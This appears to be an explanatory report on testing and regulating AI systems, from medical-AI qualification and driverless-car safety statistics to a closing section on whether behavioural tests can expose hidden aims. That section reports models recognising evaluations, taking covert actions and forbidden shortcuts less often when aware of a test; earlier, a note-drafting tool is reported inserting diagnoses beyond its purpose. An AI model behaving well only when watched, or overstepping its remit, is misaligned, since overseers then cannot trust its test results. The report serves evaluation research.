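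EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes software that uses two neural networks. The first labels each pixel of the scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooning, scar tissue or something else. The second, trained on the scores of ten expert pathologists, turns the pattern of labels into grades. Users can display the first network's labels as a coloured overlay, but the overlay does not show why a pattern receives a 2 and not a 1.

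The main test used 1,501 biopsy samples from three completed drug trials. The reference was the consensus of two expert pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. Eight other pathologists then graded the samples without help, and six experts did so with AIM-NASH. PathAI compared both sets of grades with the consensus using a measure called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average disagreement observed) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

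Disagreement here is the number of grades between two scores. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If two readers differ by 0.4 grades on average, and would differ by 1.0 if they assigned their grades at random, kappa is 0.6. To pass, pathologists using AIM-NASH had to have a kappa no more than 0.1 below that of pathologists without it, even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.

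| Agreement with the expert consensus (kappa) | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooned cells | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Pathologists using AIM-NASH passed the test on all four features, and were clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, where experts disagree most. The tool was also more consistent than pathologists. When laboratories at different sites scanned the same slides, its grades matched 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature, while pairs of pathologists agreed on only 45% to 70% of cases.

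However, consistent grades are not necessarily correct. AIM-NASH learned from pathologists and was tested against other pathologists, so the results show that it agrees with a panel more closely than a single expert does, but not that its grades better predict which patients will develop liver failure. Trials also often use a panel instead of a single reader. When PathAI compared AIM-NASH with a second panel, the tool agreed with the reference slightly less well than that panel did, though the difference was within the 0.1 margin.

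The last two columns of the table are almost identical, so the pathologists' review hardly changed the tool's accuracy. This is partly because reviewers rejected a grade only if they disagreed with it by two or more, which happened in fewer than 2% of cases. They disagreed by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases. Both agencies still require the review, and it has other uses, such as spotting a poor sample or signs of another disease.

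EMA also accepted some weak results. PathAI tested the overlays on 160 small areas of tissue for each feature, and the overlay for ballooned cells narrowly missed its target. One of the three judges had counted a group of cells as ballooned, but the other two had not. EMA noted that the study had formally failed, but accepted the overlays as an aid because pathologists would also examine the tissue themselves.

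AIM-NASH was also less reliable for early scarring. Only 0.9% of the samples showed no scarring, and the tool missed the 0.1 margin when separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest. It was 9.3 percentage points better than single pathologists at recognising stages 2 and 3, but 8.6 points worse at ruling them out. Using it to select patients at these stages for a trial would therefore enrol more eligible people but also more ineligible ones.

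To see how much this might matter, EMA looked at finished trials that PathAI had rescored with AIM-NASH alone. In one trial, the drug pegbelfermin had a statistically significant effect only with AIM-NASH's grades. In another, low doses of semaglutide looked less effective with AIM-NASH's grades than with the pathologists'. EMA was somewhat reassured that the changes went in both directions, but this evidence is limited because nobody knows which set of grades was right.

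Randomisation gives better protection. If the tool's errors are unrelated to the treatment, they affect the drug and placebo groups alike, and usually make a real benefit harder to detect. But a drug could appear to work if it changed how liver tissue looks without making it healthier, and the change misled the software in the treated group only. PathAI tested the tool on samples from trials of three drugs, so using it for a drug that acts differently extrapolates beyond that evidence.

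EMA's limits deal with some of these risks. The tool may assist one central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, and that pathologist must accept or reject each grade. The slides must be scanned on an Aperio AT2. The permission does not cover judging whether patients have developed cirrhosis, the most severe scarring. It applies only to the current, "locked" version, which PathAI may not retrain without documenting the change and perhaps seeking qualification again.

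FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December and also left the final interpretation to the pathologist. It based its decision on a more modest finding than EMA's, that pathologists using the tool agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

### Approving updates in advance

Locking a model makes its test results easier to rely on, but it stops the maker from correcting mistakes. EMA has no simple procedure for updating a qualified tool. Each drug company that uses a changed version of AIM-NASH must describe all the changes in its own application, and EMA may prefer a new qualification if there are many changes.

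Since December 2022, the law has also let FDA approve a device together with a plan for changing it, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks involved. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application. IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances included such a plan by 2025.

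A maker of stroke software might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could require testing on at least 300 new scans and a sensitivity at least as high as the approved version's. If the update failed, the maker would keep the old version. A change in purpose, such as diagnosing brain tumours, would be outside the plan and need a new application.

Repeated attempts can undermine such a test. Suppose an update that should fail has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries 20 such updates, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each one. It should also compare every update with the approved version, because small losses could otherwise add up, as in a chain of predicates. American law partly guards against this by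 requiring any other company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version from before the planned changes.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored these plans in a programme called AI Airlock, which studies how existing rules apply to real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products between April 2025 and March 2026. One was a tool from England's National Health Service that writes summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its plan covered changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring system. The developers monitor the rate of invented statements and the completeness of the summaries, and the same measures determine whether an update can go ahead.

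The MHRA concluded that the type of technical change does not determine how important the change is. For example, DeepX AI helps assess possible skin cancers. If a clinic stopped asking a doctor to confirm its results, the model would stay the same, but its mistakes could do more harm. Draft UK regulations from 2026 would formally allow change control plans, but only for products that an outside body checks before sale.

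### What happens after approval

Regulators increasingly rely on post-market surveillance to catch problems that tests before sale missed, but makers publish little evidence that they do it well. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues examined the documents FDA published for 692 devices. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning one that follows new patients as they come in. Some makers may have done studies that these documents do not mention.

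Ordinary incident reports are a poor way to detect errors by AI systems. A hospital notices when a pump stops, but it may never find out that software overlooked a small tumour. If doctors follow up only the patients whom the software flags, they will discover its false alarms but few of its missed cases. The MHRA notes that current rules are designed for problems that show up as identifiable incidents, while an AI system may get worse gradually.

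The AI Airlock results show that tests before sale can mislead even when the software works as designed. The developers of TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, tested a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the software into going beyond its purpose. The safeguard worked well in simulations but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software. A second safeguard, which removes invented statements, worked in both settings.

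TORTUS could also go beyond its purpose unprompted. The MHRA reports signs of this, such as a possible diagnosis in what should be a plain record, in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and 20% with them. A written statement that the product does not diagnose would not have prevented this behaviour.

Human review may weaken as software improves. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so about one item in 90 was wrong. A doctor who finds almost no mistakes for weeks may start to skim the notes and miss a serious one. MHRA's evidence for this comes mainly from workshop participants rather than measurements of doctors' behaviour. MHRA suggests that makers could monitor how long users spend reviewing outputs and how much they edit them. AIM-NASH raises the same issue because EMA relies on a pathologist to check grades that are usually acceptable.

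It can also be hard to tell whether a change in performance is real. Octopath, which examines tissue for cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week. In its report, the MHRA attributes the variation to changes in the patients, but chance alone could also cause large swings. With 50 cancers a week, a constant sensitivity of 91% would usually give weekly results between about 83% and 99%. For rare diseases, a maker might need years to detect a serious decline.

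Regulators have not settled how to do this monitoring. EMA wrote in its opinion on AIM-NASH that nobody had found a satisfactory way to measure how AI models get worse over time. In 2025, FDA asked the industry for practical methods (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

### What could a study of simulated patients support?

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

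In the version of the simulation described in a 2025 preprint, researchers turned published case reports into interactive puzzles. The doctor or AI system saw a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full report supplied the answers and made up plausible results for tests the report did not mention. Another model marked the diagnosis.

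Microsoft's study supports a strong tested-conditions claim: the system is much better than generalist doctors at diagnosing simulated cases like these. The study could help justify a clinical trial and provide part of the evidence for an application. In a discussion paper, FDA (2026) described evaluating generative AI devices through benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation, and the study would fit the first stage.

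This evidence would not be enough to approve a product that diagnoses real patients. The hard cases were all published because the patient had a notable disease, so they cannot show how often the system would suspect a serious illness in someone who doesn't have one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients are seriously ill. If the system wrongly suspected a serious illness in 10% of the other 950, it would send 95 people for unnecessary tests. The published cases cannot show whether the true rate is 1% or 30%.

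Real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and describe pain in their own words, while the simulator answers from an orderly written report. In hospital, a generalist would usually call a specialist about a very hard case, so the doctors' 36% is not the error rate that patients now face. The study also does not show whether doctors make better decisions with the system, or whether their patients do better.

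The evidence needed would depend on the intended use. If Microsoft wanted the system to offer suggestions to doctors, it could test doctors on the same cases with and without the system, then confirm the benefit in a few hospitals. If the system were to diagnose patients alone, a regulator would want a prospective trial that included many people with minor complaints. The company would probably need the De Novo route or premarket approval, because FDA's list contained no device with a language model that could serve as a predicate.

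One version of the product might not need FDA review. American law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided that it does not analyse medical images and that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. Under this exemption, an explanation can replace regulatory review of the test results. But a language model can easily write a convincing explanation that may not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check the stated reasons against the patient's record, but may not have time in an emergency.

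## How much testing would show that a serious failure is rare?

Medical AI usually makes mistakes often enough that a test on a few hundred patients will reveal them. The worst failures of cars and aircraft are much rarer. In 2013 one person died for roughly every 92 million miles that Americans drove, and aviation rules call for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If a test finds no such failures, the system may be safe or the test may have been too short.

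### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a regulator needs a test so long that a system with a failure rate of p would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

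Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The number rises to about 4.6/p at 99% confidence and falls to 0.7/p at 50%.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a system whose failure rate was exactly at the limit would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once in the test. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this system is good enough. Working out that probability also requires a judgement, made before the test, of how good the system was likely to be.

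### Two targets

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

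That figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. Each death makes the required distance longer:

| Deaths during the test | Trials needed for 95% confidence | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 964 million |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it extends the test after every death until the results meet the standard, a car that is no safer than a human driver has more than a 5% chance of passing.

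Measuring the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3/p is only about 4 million miles.

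For aircraft, p is one in a billion per hour, so 3/p is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies of the system continuously would still take about 340 years. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

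### Why fixing bugs and adding backups don't solve the problem

Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing could not certify software to such targets. Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini, of City University in London and a research institute in Pisa, wrote the other. Both papers examined the obvious ways to shorten the test.

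One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and predict the final failure rate from the trend. But common bugs show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In the test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined for one military-style command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program to the aviation target and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take more than 300,000 years to find. A fix can also introduce a worse bug.

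Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately get the same ones wrong, much as toxicity models built on the same published data miss the same chemicals. Testing also cannot easily show that versions are independent. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

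Computers have since become fast enough to simulate an enormous number of test runs. Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had relaxed one limit. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

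Designers can also avoid needing such reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant then has to provide the remaining protection, for example through a separate shutdown system. Showing that software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is practical. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop similarly argues that less reliable software may be tolerable if other safeguards stop most failures from causing accidents and engineers correct each fault once it appears.

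### What the rule assumes

The 3/p rule gives the right answer only if the trials are independent, the test inputs resemble real use, the system stays the same and someone notices every failure.

**Independence** fails when one trial repeats much of another. Suppose a tester puts 3,000 questions to a chatbot and it makes no dangerous mistake, but the questions are 300 originals with ten wordings each. If the chatbot treats all ten wordings alike, the test effectively has only 300 trials and shows a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a million miles driven around one sunny suburb are weaker evidence of a self-driving car's safety than a million miles spread over many roads and seasons. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the assumption of independence with a model in which a failure can make the next one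 more or less likely. Assessors can use the model to check how much a claim depends on independence.

Realistic test inputs matter because a system's failure rate depends on the environment it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Tests that are harder than real use exaggerate the failure rate. Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

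The assumption that AI developers break most often is that the software stays the same throughout testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them. Suppose a fleet covers 50 million miles every three months and receives new software every two months. Each version drives about 33 million miles, so even if it causes no deaths, the record shows only that its death rate is below 9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate. Developers can count miles from earlier versions only if they have reason to think that the updates made nothing worse.

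Failures can be hard to recognise, too. Many driverless cars have a monitor that can overrule the main driving software and brake. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done. Logs can also mislead if they record failures without their type. An unnecessary stop and a missed pedestrian are both failures, but a safety claim has to treat them differently. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even assessors who tried to be cautious with such logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

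### Starting from what is already known

The 3/p rule uses only the test results. This seems to waste information, because every company has some reason to think a car is safe before putting it on the road. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine that earlier confidence, called the prior, with the test results. But ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors rarely have grounds for one. When failures are very rare, the details they invent to complete it can largely determine the answer.

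Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver", and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. If the test produces no failures, the worst case puts the remaining 10% on a car that only just misses that target, because such a car is the hardest to rule out by testing. A much worse car would soon fail.

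The calculation is easiest to follow with odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good. Driving n miles without a death multiplies those odds by about

e^((p − ε) × n)

where p is the limit, here the human death rate, and ε is the much lower rate that the designers aimed for. To reach 95% confidence the odds must be 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

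| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The main objection to the method is that the claim can rest entirely on the prior, as the last row shows. If the assessor is already 95% sure of the claim, the car needs no test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one of the method's developers agreed that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

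One possible source of 90% confidence is a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula: if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% requires eight successes and no failures. Here a success would be a similar car that really was 100 times safer than a human driver, and confirming that for a single car by the 3/p rule would take about 27 billion miles.

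A better source for the prior is a part of the car that engineers can check by ordinary means, because a prior without such support reflects only the developer's optimism. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety system, separate from the neural networks, that can stop the car. If engineers can verify its design and show that it covers the dangerous situations, they have mechanistic evidence for part of the claim, which leaves less to establish by road testing.

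The method can also require many more miles when a car moves to a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, which was enough for the claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because driving in the first city cannot remove the 20% doubt that the second is more dangerous. The same figures apply to a software update.

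### What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes by far the largest record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that they drove 50 million of these miles in the last three months of that period. At that pace the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, compared with the 12.5 years RAND calculated for 100 cars.

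The total is almost exactly 275 million, but it does not pass RAND's test because at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. Neither crash seems to have been the software's fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 43% of the time. Two deaths are therefore almost no evidence of whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Clubic also notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

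The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark built from police reports and adjusted for the streets where its cars drive:

| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. A count of three could come from a true average as high as about nine, but that is still far below 58. Waymo raised the human figure for all injuries because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%.

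The evidence for individual cities is weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which it lists as a 100% reduction. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and the benchmark predicts about two serious crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, analysed about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its rate of crashes that would normally be reported to police was 68% lower. In Austin, the rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The institute's analysis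 was independent, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. Other companies do not have to disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the gap in accidents may come from good automatic braking. The benchmark still suits a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because the city wants to know how they compare with the traffic they would replace. Someone judging the driving software would want a comparison with attentive people in new cars, which would probably show a smaller gap. Phil Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall figures can hide unusual failures and traffic jams.

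This is a strong tested-conditions claim about injuries on city streets. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and the record covers many software versions. The record also did not exist when Waymo first let its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. A company can collect such evidence only by putting the public at some risk, so the first decision has to rest on other evidence.

### Safety cases

For that first decision, Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear and rail industries use them too.

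A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can examine. For a driverless taxi the main claim might be: "On surface streets in Phoenix, this version will cause fewer serious injuries than average human drivers." Supporting it might require the company to show that

- it has identified the ways the car could hurt someone
- the car stops safely if a sensor or computer fails, as tests with deliberately broken parts show
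- the driving software handles the situations common in Phoenix, as simulations, track tests and miles with a safety driver show
- the car will not operate in conditions it handles badly, such as a dust storm
- the company will notice if crashes become more frequent, and will withdraw the cars.

The argument should also state its assumptions, such as that the simulator reproduces how pedestrians behave. A reviewer can then look for facts that would undermine each step. For example, if the simulated pedestrians never run, the third claim is much weaker. This format also shows regulators which parts of the argument rest on measurement and which on judgement.

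Industry standards cover different parts of the safety argument. As Salako and Muhammad describe them, ISO 26262 covers components that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but still cause harm, for example because a camera cannot see well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and ANSI/UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a self-driving car's safety claims.

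A safety case can be well organised and still be wrong, and the maker, who usually writes it, has an interest in the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger. The official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

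The United Nations has drafted rules for driverless cars that combine several of these approaches. Manufacturers would have to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and monitor and report on their cars after sale. The draft covers automated driving more generally than the earlier UN Regulation 157, which applies only to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which planned to vote on it in June. UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not apply anywhere before 2027. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

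The draft spreads the evidence over the car's life rather than requiring 275 million test miles before sale, and reports from early cars help decide whether more should follow. Salako and Muhammad describe a statistical method by Bishop and colleagues based on the same idea. A company starts with a small fleet, so that little harm is possible while confidence is low, and expands only as safe miles accumulate.

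### Learning assurance for aircraft

Aviation regulators did not require companies to do the impossible and prove by testing that serious failures of flight software were rare. DO-178B, the guideline for such software in 1993, set no numerical failure rate because no method of estimating one was trustworthy enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that DO-178B's successor still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, for the same reason. Authorities instead look at how the company developed the software. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace every part of the code to a written requirement and test each condition that can affect a decision.

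Littlewood and Strigini described this as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 they complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much such practices improve the chances of success. They also noted that others had used their argument to defend the practice, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate, regulators are right not to demand proof of it.

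Neural networks do not fit this approach, because no written requirement corresponds to a particular weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed learning assurance, which applies similar discipline to data and training. EASA's 2024 concept paper describes it for systems that assist a human or work alongside one.

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. The company first defines the conditions in which the network will work, such as the range of altitudes, light, weather and runway types. It then shows that its images cover those conditions, including combinations such as snow at dusk, and that their labels are correct. It documents how it chose and trained the model, and tests it on images not used in training. Finally, it checks that the version installed on the aircraft's computer behaves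 like the one it tested, since engineers often compress a network to make it fit. An independent reviewer examines the data and the training.

Much of this resembles what the OECD asks of toxicity models, including a defined domain and tests on new data. Learning assurance would catch many ordinary causes of failure, such as a gap in the training images. It does not explain how the network recognises a runway or produce a failure rate, so the 1993 objection still applies.

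EASA's answer has been to begin with less critical functions. Aviation rules sort failures by their worst likely effect, and the 3/p rule shows how differently testing works for each class:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (for example, a much heavier workload for the crew) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
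| Hazardous (for example, a few deaths) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic (usually the loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

In its concept paper, EASA expected not to accept machine learning, at least at first, in software at the two most demanding assurance levels, which normally correspond to hazardous and catastrophic failures. That restriction limits neural networks to the lower levels, where a company could realistically do enough testing to support its development records.

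Learning assurance is still moving from guidance to regulation. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. It planned a further proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Until final rules are in force, a company that wants to certify a neural network has to agree the details with EASA for each project.

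## Can behavioural tests show that a model has no hidden aims, and would looking inside help?

A hidden aim is a lasting tendency to work towards something a model's developers did not intend, which does not show in its ordinary answers. A model without such an aim would have a clean test record, but so would one that has an aim and behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Enough test miles can show that a car seldom crashes, because the car drives the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each.

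### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden aim. The 5% is a judgement, since nobody has counted how often training produces such models. Suppose also that the tests expose a hidden aim nine times in ten and never give a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have a hidden aim and 950 would not. All 950 would pass, and so would five of the 50. A model that passes therefore has a 5 in 955 chance of having a hidden aim, or about 0.5%.

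Now suppose that a model with a hidden aim recognises the tests nine times in ten and behaves well when it does. Of the 50 such models, 45 recognise the tests and pass. The tests catch nine-tenths of the other five, so on average 45.5 of the 50 pass. The chance that a passing model has a hidden aim is now 45.5 in 995.5, or about 4.6%, barely lower than the 5% chance before testing.

In general, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by

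1 − c × (1 − r)

where r is the probability that the model recognises the tests and c is the share of hidden aims that the tests catch when it does not. In the example this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.91. Perfecting the tests, so that c is 1, would only lower it to 0.90. Making them harder to recognise helps much more. If r fell to 0.5, a pass would cut the 5% to about 2.8%, and if r fell to 0.1, to about 1%.

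Whether repeating the tests helps depends on how the model recognises them. The tests may all share a giveaway, such as scenarios that are tidier than real life, and a model that notices it once will then notice it every time. Or the model may recognise each test by chance, independently of the others.

| Tests passed | Chance of a hidden aim, if one giveaway runs through all the tests | Chance of a hidden aim, if recognition is fresh luck each time |
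|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the middle column, repeating the tests catches only the few models that did not recognise them, because the other 45 pass however often they take them. The middle column makes the safer assumption for a set of tests that one team wrote with the same tools. The assessor would learn more from a second set written by different people, or from records of real use, than from repeating the first.

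### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is what guessing would score. The human comparison group had 0.92.

Newer models consider whether they are being tested without being prompted to. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives this finding from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published on 2 December 2026.

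That figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test. A model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that the situation is real, or decide that it is a test and behave as it would have anyway. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. If the model wondered about this in 90% of ordinary conversations too, it would be generally suspicious and not especially good at spotting tests.

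Developers also report that newer models show more awareness of being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI acknowledging that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

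Comparisons between models from different companies are less reliable. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that rankings could change depending on which model had produced the real-use transcripts. A question that drew out one model's awareness very well could do little better than chance on another.

### Does it change what they do?

A regulator cares mainly about whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Researchers have studied this by making models more or less aware of the test and comparing the results. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reports the results of an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers removed passages about being in a test from the model's written reasoning in some runs and inserted such passages in others. *Fable 5.2 is a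 Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quicker experiment using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. It added one sentence telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark.

| Model and behaviour | With less awareness of a test | With more awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions (passages removed) | 24.2% | 13.2% |
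| o3, covert actions (passages inserted) | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Fable 5.1, forbidden shortcuts | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2, forbidden shortcuts | 34% | 7% |

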